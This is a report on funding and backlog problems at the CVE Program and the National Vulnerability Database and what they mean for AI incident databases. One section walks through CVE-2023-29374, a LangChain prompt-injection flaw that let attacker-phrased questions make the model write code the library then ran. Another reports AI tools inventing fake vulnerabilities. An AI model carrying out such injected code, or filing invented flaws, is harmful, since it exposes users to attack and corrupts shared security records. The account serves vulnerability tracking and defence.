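# The CVE Funding Scare and the NVD Backlog as Warnings for AI Incident Databases

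## What do vulnerability databases and AI incident databases record, and who pays for them?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a public catalog of known weaknesses in software and hardware. Each entry has a unique number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same weakness. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a separate US government database built on that catalog. Its analysts add each weakness's severity, its type and the exact products that have it, which most users need to know before they can act. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation operates the CVE Program under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce, runs the NVD.

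CVE and the NVD have both had trouble with contracts and money. NIST's analysts fell far behind on the NVD in 2024, and MITRE's contract to run CVE nearly ran out in April 2025. Several newer projects now record failures of AI systems, and at least two are modeled on CVE, so both episodes are relevant to how those projects should be run and funded.

### From discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Before 1999, vulnerabilities had no shared names. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, repeats an example from the paper that first proposed CVE. A flaw discovered in a file-sharing system in 1991 had one name in a commercial database and another in a scanning tool, and an advisory grouped it with other flaws under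 a third title. Anyone who wanted to know whether all three covered the same flaw had to read the descriptions and judge.

Under the CVE Program, whoever finds a vulnerability contacts a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization authorized to assign CVE identifiers and publish records within its own scope. Most CNAs are software makers that cover their own products. Others are open-source maintainers, national response teams or security researchers. The CNA reserves an identifier, checks the report, fills in the details and publishes the record, or rejects it if, for example, it duplicates an earlier one. MITRE serves as a CNA of last resort for vulnerabilities that fall in no other CNA's scope. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, counted 506 CNAs in February 2026 and reported about 212 new records a day.

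These records can be thin. Many lack usable product names, version ranges or weakness types, and Leiserson and colleagues fault the program for never setting clear expectations of completeness. That is the gap the NVD fills. Within about an hour of publication, NIST's system copies the new record automatically, and analysts then do what NIST calls enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out the steps:

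1. An analyst reads the references in the record, searches the web for other public material and tags the links by type.
2. The analyst picks a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of recurring coding errors.
3. If nobody has scored the vulnerability yet, the analyst gives it a severity score out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.
4. The analyst writes a statement of the affected products and versions in a machine-readable format, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).
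5. A second, experienced team member checks the result.

The product statement takes the most time, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). It is also the hardest part to replace, since CISA stopped writing such statements in December 2024 and left NIST as the only government source. (Since April 2026 NIST has enriched only the CVE records it counts as priorities.)

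Scanning tools depend on this kind of data. A scanner compares what an organization has installed with the lists of affected products, and a patching team works through the matches, usually starting with the most dangerous. The order matters because few organizations can install every update at once. Updates need testing, and other systems may depend on the old version.

### One record: CVE-2023-29374

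LangChain is an open-source library for building applications with large language models. One of its components, LLMMathChain, answered math questions by having a model write Python code, which the library ran. An attacker could phrase a question so that the model wrote the attacker's code instead, a technique called prompt injection, and LangChain would run it.

MITRE assigned the identifier and published the record on April 5, 2023. The original entry in the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) consists of a one-sentence description and four links. Its fields for vendor, product, version and weakness type all contain "n/a", and it has no severity score. The affected versions, LangChain through 0.0.131, are listed in the description but not in the version field, so software that reads only that field can't find them.

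CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2023-29374* (2023), a copy of the NVD entry on the site of Luxembourg's computer incident response center, shows that NIST's analysts added a severity score of 9.8 ("critical"), the weakness type CWE-74 (injection) and a product statement covering every LangChain version up to and including 0.0.131. In February 2025, nearly two years after publication, CISA added its own score and weakness type to the CVE record, but no product statement. Its score and weakness type matched NIST's.

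Other organizations reuse this information. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same score and weakness type. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an advisory for a tool that checks the libraries a project depends on, links to entries on GitHub, in a Python community database and in the NVD. GitHub and the Python database each use their own numbering, so the CVE identifier shows that the entries describe the same vulnerability.

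Without the CVE identifier, some of those other entries might still have appeared, but a team that received one alert under GitHub's number and another under the Python number would have to read both to find out whether they described the same problem, as in the 1990s. The NVD entry would probably be missing too, because NIST takes its records from the CVE list, so a failure at CVE also affects the NVD.

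A failure at the NVD does less damage. Without NIST's work on the LangChain vulnerability, everyone could still refer to CVE-2023-29374, read the description and follow the links to the fix, but they would lose automatic matching and ranking. A scanner that relied on NVD product data could miss an installed copy of LangChain 0.0.131. A person could see from the description that attackers could run their own code, but the official record had no severity score for a tool to sort by until CISA added one in 2025. A competent engineer can make up the loss for a single record in a few minutes, but most teams can't do that for 212 records a day. They have to pay for a commercial product or leave some records unchecked, and the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General concluded that slow enrichment makes critical vulnerabilities more likely to stay open.

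### Who pays for CVE and the NVD

The US government has always been the CVE Program's only funder. CISA pays MITRE, which runs the program through a federally funded research center. The money covers central functions such as the website, the database and the recruitment of new CNAs, while the CNAs themselves work largely as volunteers. Leiserson and colleagues found little public information about the program's budget, and even members of its own board have complained that they cannot see the funding. This was the situation in October 2025. CISA has since released a new framework for the program, which O'Flaherty (2026) covers in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

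NIST funds the NVD from its own budget, with contributions from other agencies. In fiscal year 2023, CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding, which implies a total of roughly $7.5 million. CISA did not renew the contribution in fiscal year 2024. NIST reported that the NVD had about 300,000 unique users in the 30 days before April 7, 2026, and that they downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day in total.

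CISA's money was therefore behind both systems until 2024, although two different organizations ran them.

### Vulnerabilities, flaws and incidents

AI databases cover more than vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any condition or behavior of an AI system that can violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. An "incident" is an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

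The LangChain bug is a vulnerability because it gave attackers a way in, though CISA's note on the record lists no known exploitation. A translation system that regularly turns a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a man has a flaw. No attacker is involved, and there may be no single version to patch. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an incident. Authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care.

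These terms overlap more than the examples suggest. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" and "hazard" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that security people use "vulnerability" and safety engineers use "hazard". Editors of the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of AI incidents, also count near misses as incidents. One early entry concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

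Events are also harder to count than bugs. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that nobody can say exactly when the Dutch scandal began or ended, or whether it should be one entry or one for each family. A CVE record can usually name a product and a range of versions for a scanner to match, but the public reports of many AI incidents contain no technical detail of that kind.

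Some AI problems fit the older system. LangChain's did because ordinary software ran the malicious code. The CVE Program has set up an AI working group, but as of October 2025 Leiserson and colleagues could find no clear strategy on whether to catalog weaknesses inside a model itself.

### The AI databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, and was partly inspired by CVE. Anyone can submit a report, typically a published account of something that went wrong. Human editors decide whether it belongs and group reports of the same event under one incident number. McGregor (2026), the Collaborative's executive director, explains the database's name in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop. "Accidents" would have left out deliberate harm, and "vulnerabilities" did not describe events. By the time of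 the workshop, in May 2026, the collection had reached 6,173 reports.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor also draws on public reports, but with different methods and tools. It tracks incidents that have caused harm and hazards that have not yet caused any.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), another project inspired by CVE, belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Users submit its cases, which fall under security, ethics or performance.

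MITRE, which runs CVE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalog of the ways people attack AI systems. Organizations can use its incident-sharing form to report attacks on any vendor's AI.

Longpre and colleagues compared these four with eight other channels for reporting AI problems, among them the forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the OECD they assessed its proposed common reporting framework. The four differ a good deal:

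| | Accepts | Fields (required / total) | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordinates with other bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 / 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 / 29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 / 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 / 53 | No | No | Yes |

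Of the 12 schemes, only three allow anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations. OpenAI's form for security bugs has seven fields, while ATLAS's has 53. The developers' forms cover only their own systems. The schemes also use different categories, so a report made in one is hard to translate into another.

Some attacks work on many companies' models at once, and the extra work of reporting them falls on the researcher, who has to fill in a separate form for each company because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Even where coordinating bodies do share reports, Longpre and colleagues found no sign of a common machine-readable format. They offer an open-source form that can send a single report to many recipients. AI reporting has plenty of separate databases but no shared way to refer to one problem, which CVE gave software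 security in 1999.

### The AIID's finances

On January 25, 2026, the AIID appealed for money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote that the project had run for eight years on a tight budget and had outgrown it. The database held over 5,000 incident reports, collected and annotated by hand, and had reached over 400,000 active users in 2025 without any marketing. Central banks and intergovernmental organizations were among those who relied on it.

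In November 2025, the site sent out enough data to download the complete database nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded the servers' free capacity and hosting costs jumped. McGregor suspected that some of the new users were AI agents. The project also needed money to add and label incidents, maintain its code, work on methods for cataloging incidents and start new datasets.

McGregor listed ways to fund an AI incident database, including government support, paid access and advertising. The AIID team still hoped for grants to extend its work, but McGregor doubted that philanthropy suits maintenance. That doubt is understandable, because grants tend to pay for new projects and a database mostly needs routine upkeep.

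The plan was to find corporate sponsors in the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps companies follow rules and manage risk. A one-year trial would start with a limited number of independent AI safety and compliance organizations, led by the company Trustible. Sponsors would get direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, and joint branding.

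This would free the AIID from dependence on any one government, but it would also give firms that sell AI compliance services a say in how the main public record of AI incidents develops. Those firms do better when incidents look frequent and serious.

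## Why did the National Vulnerability Database fall behind, and has it caught up?

The NVD fell behind in February 2024 because the contract for its analysts ran out before NIST had a replacement. It has not caught up. NIST enriched more records in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the backlog still grew. In April 2026, the agency stopped trying to enrich every record.

### The stoppage

Contractors do the NVD's enrichment, and before 2024 they generally kept pace with new CVE records. In mid-February 2024 they nearly stopped. NIST warned users of temporary delays "during this transition" and said it was setting up a consortium to improve the program. The Record's *Vulnerability database backlog due to increased volume, changes in 'support,' NIST says* (2024) reported that in March NIST analyzed 199 of the 3,370 vulnerabilities it received. NIST's *NVD Program Announcement* (2024) attributed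 the backlog to an increase in software, and therefore in vulnerabilities, and to "a change in interagency support". In April, more than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary asking for an investigation. The letter's organizer said that neither NIST nor the Commerce Department replied.

In May 2024 CISA began enriching CVE records itself, in a project called Vulnrichment. The same month, NIST awarded the company Analygence a new enrichment contract and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. It missed that deadline and had not announced a new one by the end of 2025.

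Accounts differ on when the backlog reached 13,000 vulnerabilities. The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* (2026) dates this to February 2024, but the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, whose evaluation the article covers, dates it to the start of June. June must be right, because analysts were keeping up until February. Around the start of April, NIST had analyzed about half of the 8,785 vulnerabilities it had received that year, leaving roughly 4,400. It analyzed almost none over the next two months, which would bring the backlog to about 11,000, close to the June figure. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000.

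### Lost money or a lapsed contract?

The "change in interagency support" was at least partly a loss of funding. CISA, which had been covering about half of the NVD's costs, paid nothing in fiscal year 2024. NIST's own budget fell by 12% that year, as The Record reported, so the agency had little to spare. NIST provided $2.285 million in one-time funds for the NVD in fiscal 2024 and another $2 million in 2025. If the rest of the NVD's budget stayed flat, the program had about $6 million in 2024, a fifth less than the year before. The April letter's signatories also put the cut at 20%, a figure NIST would not confirm.

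In March 2024, NIST processed only 6% of the vulnerabilities it received. The contract explains this much better than the cut of a fifth, which might slow the work by about a fifth. Only small businesses could compete for the contract, and in January 2021 a larger company bought NIST's contractor, making it ineligible for the renewal. The inspector general found that NIST's managers knew this as early as July 2022, which gave them 19 months to bring in a replacement before February 2024. They took until May, and the new analysts did not finish their training until November.

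Losing CISA's money may well have made the new contract harder to award. NIST and the inspector general disagree about whether the division in charge of the NVD asked for more. According to the inspector general, the division chief was unwilling to ask, citing other priorities, and NIST's leadership moved funds only after enrichment had nearly stopped for over a month. NIST's lawyers replied that the division did ask, and that the inspector general knew it. Both accounts could be true if the requests came late, but the lawyers gave no dates.

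The lawyers also pointed out that the lapse coincided with the spread of AI and a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. That helps explain why the backlog was so hard to clear later, but not why the analysts stopped in February 2024, because more vulnerabilities would lengthen the backlog without stopping their work.

### Why the new team didn't clear it

The September target was never realistic. Clearing 13,000 records in four months would have meant processing 3,250 a month on top of new records, and the inspector general put the total at about 6,200 a month. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that it could have managed about 5,300 even with every analyst trained and working only on enrichment.

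Besides enriching records, NIST's analysts answered emails from the public and helped with another NIST program. NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD and was slow to use CISA's work. Its system could not show who had supplied each piece of data, and analysts had to complete every field before publishing a record. NIST did not want CISA's scores to look like its own, so it left them out until March 2025. That is a respectable reason, but both agencies were working from the same public information while thousands of records were backlogged.

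NIST told its analysts to start with the most dangerous vulnerabilities, including those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The inspector general checked 226 vulnerabilities that NIST had not yet analyzed when they entered the catalog between February 2024 and December 2025. For 34% of them, NIST took longer than one weekday. NIST had set no time limit, so the inspector general chose one weekday, but federal agencies have only two weeks to fix anything in the catalog.

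NIST and CISA also duplicated some of each other's work. The inspector general found at least 21,000 duplicated activities between May 2024 and December 2025, some of them by a contractor working for both agencies. This wasted about $200,000, which per year is less than 2% of the NVD's 2023 cost, so it can't be why the NVD fell behind. No longer calculating severity scores for vulnerabilities that already have one would save more, about $800,000 over two years.

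The better evidence for less scoring is that by August 2025 nearly 80% of the organizations submitting CVE records already included a score. The Record reported that NIST's severity scores match those of independent assessors only 12% of the time, but that figure measures agreement among the inspector general's own specialists. Three of them rated a random sample, two to each vulnerability, and gave identical ratings for 8 out of 69. Ratings counted as identical only if every component matched, so two specialists could differ on one component and still reach similar scores. NIST answered that its analysts train for several months and double-check all scores, which makes the result an argument for having them. NIST has a point, because disagreement among people without that training is weak evidence of how often people with it would disagree.

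The inspector general surveyed the people who had signed the April 2024 letter, and 75% of those who answered said they relied on the NVD less than before. The signers had already complained in public, so they are not a representative sample of users. Even so, 80% of respondents agreed that the NVD provides data they can't get elsewhere.

### The queue arithmetic

Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) gives 48,185 new CVE records for 2025, up from about 40,000 in 2024. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in its previous best year, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026), but the backlog still grew by about 6,200 records. SecurityWeek had already reported in April 2025 that NIST was back to its old speed, but that this was no longer enough because submissions had jumped by 32%.

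The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records in 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, about double its total for all of 2025. If the average pace up to mid-November holds, the year will end at around 115,000.

The table applies two enrichment rates to both years. The first is the rate NIST achieved in 2025. The second is the inspector general's estimate of 5,300 CVEs a month, or 63,600 a year, if every analyst were trained and worked only on enrichment.

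| | New records | Enriched | Change in backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, as it happened | 48,185 | about 42,000 | about +6,200 |
| 2025, at the full-capacity estimate | 48,185 | 63,600 | about −15,400 |
| 2026, at NIST's 2025 rate | about 115,000 | 42,000 | about +73,000 |
| 2026, at the full-capacity estimate | about 115,000 | 63,600 | about +51,000 |

The full-capacity rate is optimistic, since NIST has never reached it, even for one month. But if it is roughly right, better management could have stopped the backlog from growing in 2025 and might have cleared most of it. By 2026 that was no longer possible. At its record 2025 rate, NIST would enrich a little over a third of 2026's new records, and the backlog would more than triple during the year.

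### How much of the growth is AI?

Forecasts underestimated the number of new records. In February, the researcher Jerry Gamblin predicted about 44,000 for 2026. His *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised that to about 66,000, with 5,499 in August. The actual August figure was 10,740, according to a count by Google researchers reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026).

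Most observers attribute the rise to AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams also expected about 66,000 CVEs in 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed the rise mostly to such tools. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". He may be right, but VulnCheck has an interest in the matter because it sells vulnerability data and publishes CVE records. Gamblin said the total could move up or down depending on VulnCheck's output and on a GitHub campaign to publish records for older advisories. Those older advisories add to NIST's workload even though they don't reflect newly discovered vulnerabilities.

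*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides better evidence from Project Glasswing, a program that began in April 2026. Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese firms, so Mosk used them as a comparison group. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and the new vulnerabilities were no less serious than the old ones.

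By Mosk's counts, products from the 13 firms in the study account for about a sixth of the vulnerabilities published since April 2026, up from 9% before, and roughly a fifth of the increase in monthly volume. The rest of the increase comes from other products, and nobody has separated AI discoveries from catch-up publishing as carefully for those.

Some of the new records are also worthless. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from a single GitHub repository. The fake vulnerabilities still reached the US government's official database.

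### The April 2026 priority rule

On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. The Hacker News (2026) quoted its reason, that submissions had "increased 263% between 2020 and 2025". (The true increase is probably nearer 160%. A little over 18,000 records came out in 2020, so the 2025 total was about 2.6 times as large.) NIST now automatically enriches a record only if it meets at least one of three criteria:

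- The vulnerability is in CISA's KEV catalog. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day.
- It affects software that the federal government uses.
- It affects "critical software" as Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity, defines it.

Everything else stays in the NVD with the label "Not Scheduled". Users can ask NIST to enrich a particular record. NIST has also stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities that already have a score, which is close to what the inspector general had recommended.

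The number of records the rule covers depends almost entirely on how broadly NIST interprets the criteria for government and critical software. The KEV catalog adds very few. The inspector general's 226 cases average about ten a month, while more than 10,000 new records can arrive in a month. The 2023 LangChain vulnerability, which had no known exploitation, would get NIST's attention under this rule only if LangChain counted as government or critical software, or if someone asked.

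SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST also moved every unenriched record from before March 1, 2026 to "Not Scheduled". The inspector general had defined the backlog as records awaiting or undergoing analysis, so by that definition most of the backlog disappeared without anyone enriching the records.

There is a decent argument for triage. VulnCheck's figures, which Cornelißen reports, show attackers exploiting a steady 1.4% or so of vulnerabilities, so most enrichment goes to records of vulnerabilities that no attacker will ever use. But it is hard to know in advance which ones matter. Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026), an opinion piece, compares relying on the KEV catalog to calling a lifeguard after someone has drowned. The comparison is unfair to the rule as a whole, because the criteria for government and critical software apply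 before any attack, but it fits a vulnerability in, say, a hospital scheduling product that no federal agency runs. NIST would not automatically enrich that record until CISA knew of an attack, and a small hospital is unlikely to pay for a commercial alternative. Defenders also have less time to react, since VulnCheck's median gap between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

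### Is the priority work on time?

Even records for well-known products were delayed. Mosk downloaded the NVD's data on September 10, 2026, and found that only 71% of vulnerabilities published in the Glasswing firms' products since the program expanded in early June had a machine-readable product list. Some of the rest could have been up to three months old. By October 28 the share with a list was 93%. These firms include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, whose software the federal government uses widely, so many of the records should have qualified for priority at NIST. Mosk was preparing data for a different question and did not measure the wait for each record or report the same figures for smaller vendors, which probably do worse.

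NIST accepts that its methods have to change. In August 2026 it published a request for ideas on modernizing the NVD, with 30 questions and a deadline of October 13. Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST wants a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system and has asked how AI should fit into it. Automation could help most with product lists, the slowest step. NIST is already building a tool to let software makers submit standard product names themselves instead of emailing them in.

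Others would change who runs the database or how much funding it gets. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told The Record that NIST should hand the NVD to CISA because running a permanent operation suits CISA's mission better. That would end the duplication, but CISA withdrew half of the NVD's funding. An article in Just Security recommends that Congress fund enrichment directly, adding tens of millions of dollars a year and paying for several times as many analysts.

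That estimate is probably high, but not absurdly so. Enriching 115,000 records a year would take about 2.7 times NIST's 2025 output. If costs rose in proportion from $7.5 million in 2023, the database would need about $20 million a year. But the number of new records doubled in 2026, and if it doubles again, the database would need closer to $40 million.

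## How close did the CVE Program come to stopping in April 2025, and is it safer now?

The CVE Program came within about a day of losing its contract, but it never stopped. Its funding looks more secure now, but the program still depends on one government, and even its own board can't see the contract.

### April 15 and 16, 2025

On April 15, a letter to the CVE Board from MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum leaked online. Barsoum wrote that MITRE's "current contracting pathway" for running CVE and several related programs would expire the next day. Barsoum expected a break in service to damage national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but would get no new records after April 16.

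The harm would have depended on how long the gap lasted. The CVE Program added about 130 records a day in 2025, so a one-day gap would have been a nuisance, but a month-long gap would have left roughly 4,000 vulnerabilities without a CVE record and the NVD with nothing new to enrich.

Security professionals were alarmed. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared CVE to the Dewey Decimal System and said that without it "no one knows if they're talking about the same problem". Matt Tait of the security company Corellium expected the list to go out of date quickly. The board did not know about the problem until the letter. Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, said in March 2026 that members have no access to the contract and had since learned that they are "simply an advisory panel" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

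Late on Tuesday night, CISA extended the contract by 11 months, to March 16, 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* reports that CISA didn't announce the extension until Wednesday, hours after some board members had launched an organization to take over the program. A MITRE spokesperson told IT Brew (2025), "The CVE site will not be going down today."

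CISA could act this quickly because the contract had an option period, which is extra time the government can add on terms agreed in advance, without a new competition. The government alone decides whether to add it, and CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* points out that CISA did so unilaterally. NIST had nothing as quick in 2024, when it took about three months to replace the NVD's lapsed contract. But an option doesn't give MITRE any security, because CISA can decline to use it.

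Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) put the total value of the agreement at $57.8 million, citing federal contract documents. The agreement also covers the CWE list of coding errors. KrebsOnSecurity found an award of about $40 million from the year before on the government's spending website. Neither figure shows what CVE alone costs in a year.

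### Was it a funding cut?

Many outlets reported a funding cut. Forrester's *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains*, for example, described a memo saying that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, would cut off MITRE's funding. Barsoum was more careful in the letter, warning that a contract was expiring and adding that the government was making "considerable efforts" to keep MITRE in its role.

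CISA responded on April 23, according to CERT-EU's *CVE*. Hartman wrote for the agency in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". A CISA official later blamed a "broad internal contracting review" for the delay, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

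CISA is probably right that nobody had cut CVE's budget, since it could hardly have extended the contract in one evening without money for it. But calling the problem "contract administration" makes it sound clerical, and it happened while the government was looking for contracts to end. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that CISA had already terminated several contracts or let them lapse. The administration's Department of Government Efficiency had canceled more than $28 million of MITRE's other contracts, and MITRE was laying off 442 people.

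Money also played some part. After the extension, MITRE thanked the government for "incremental funding to keep the programs operational". KrebsOnSecurity's sources said that CVE's budget had previously been in doubt until the last minute. So Lindsey Cerkovnik, who headed the CISA branch that helps oversee CVE, went too far when she said in April 2026 that "Funding has never been an issue" (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

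Most likely, CISA had the money and meant to continue, but its approval was held up by a cost-cutting review. It is unclear whether the public outcry led to the approval. CISA exercised the option within hours of the leak, but Barsoum's letter shows that officials were already working on the problem.

If nobody approved the renewal in time, a larger budget would not have helped, but requiring CISA to decide months before a contract ends might have. The same was true of the NVD in 2024.

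### Proposed alternatives

Board members launched the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit, on April 16. Its founders had been planning it for a year, so the scare influenced the timing of the launch more than the idea behind it. They want to move the program to "a diversified funding model" outside the sole control of any government, according to IT Pro's *MITRE’s near miss* (2025). CVE would keep its numbers and records but get new funders and a new manager.

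ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the European Union Vulnerability Database. It collects public information about vulnerabilities from many sources, so it is more like the NVD than the CVE Program. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA has stressed that the database relies on CVE identifiers. It could make Europe less dependent on NIST's analysis, but if the CVE Program stopped, it too would stop receiving new CVE numbers.

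Luxembourg's computer incident response center launched GCVE, a decentralized system that gives participating organizations more autonomy over how they number vulnerabilities. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads the center, designed it with Alexander Jäger, a security engineer at Google. Of these projects, only GCVE is meant to keep issuing numbers without any central program.

The Global Vulnerability Catalog is still a proposal. Leiserson and colleagues would turn CVE into a catalog that only gives each vulnerability an identifier and a usable record. Governments, philanthropies and industry would fund it jointly, and governments other than the US would have a say in running it. National or regional programs would do the rest, including the kind of analysis the NVD does. The catalog would keep all existing CVE identifiers and start from the current record format.

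| | Identifiers | Who would pay | If the US stopped paying for CVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE Foundation | CVE's | Several funders | Could continue, if it had already taken over |
| EU database | Relies on CVE's | The EU | Would lose new CVE numbers |
| GCVE | Its own | Participants, for their own numbering | Could continue |
| Global Vulnerability Catalog | CVE's | Governments, philanthropies, industry | Would lose one funder of several |

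### Would rival catalogs make things worse?

CVE is useful because everyone uses the same number for a given vulnerability. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that rival efforts would create "split-standards", which work against the purpose of a program like CVE. Forrester's analysts expect researchers would have to report one vulnerability to several institutions, and suggest attackers could set up fake catalogs. FDD's *The Global Cyber Vulnerability Database Cannot Run on Unstable Funding* (2025) also warns of duplication and confusion, although it wrongly credits GCVE to the European Union.

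CISA has made the same case for keeping the program itself. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen wrote on the agency's behalf that fragmentation, privatization or industry capture would "put American lives and infrastructure at risk".

This is a good argument against a second set of numbers that doesn't connect to the first. It is not much of an argument against the CVE Foundation or the Global Vulnerability Catalog, which would both keep a single catalog and change who pays for it. Andersen objects that private owners would put shareholders first, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. (Industry donors could still gain influence, so the worry about capture is more reasonable.)

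Leaving CVE as it is could also cause fragmentation. Leiserson and colleagues expect the system to split unless it gets broader funding and governance, and there are signs of this in Europe. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that people there have begun discussing whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, should refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE's.

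Noble thinks people exaggerate the danger and calls translating between several sources "wholly solvable". Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, who spoke on the same panel, pointed out that today's secondary catalogs work because they build on CVE. For example, the CVE identifier links the various LangChain entries. This shared identifier makes translation easy while CVE is running, but translation would be much harder once CVE stops, which is when people would need a backup. So before an outage, a backup system would need an agreed way to match its numbers to everyone else's.

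### Who has paid since March 2026?

The US government still pays for the whole CVE Program. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before the extension ran out, and in January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's sources said that CVE had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that the program used to compete for leftover money but that now, as he understands it, "it will be funded".

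The foundation is reconsidering its plans as a result. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Allor asked.

The evidence for this improvement is mostly secondhand. One source close to the program called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see it, and a Freedom of Information Act request was still unanswered when CSO Online published its article in March. The public therefore doesn't know how much the contract is worth or when it ends.

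Noble was less impressed than Allor. "I don't think there's much difference between April [2025] and today," she said that same month, because the money still came only from the US government. She had heard that annual renewals would now go through CISA without interference from DHS headquarters. If so, another accidental lapse is less likely. But CISA would also have a chance to end the program every year, and Congress or the administration could still cut even a protected budget line.

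### The attempt to write CVE into law

The law allows CISA to run the CVE Program but doesn't require it to. Moira Bergen, a Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the lack of a requirement makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency accountable, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (June 2026).

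Two Democratic members of the House, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to change this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Their amendment would have:

- formally authorized CVE within DHS and given CISA a legal role in running it;
- required CISA and NIST to write a joint modernization plan;
- put a new board of 15 in charge of policy, with places always reserved for CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities, and rotating seats for companies, universities, researchers and other governments;
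- made enrichment part of CVE's formal mission.

The new board might have been the biggest change, because the present 24-member board mostly gives advice and MITRE makes the final decisions. The amendment would have made CVE harder to abandon quietly, but none of its reported terms guaranteed funding.

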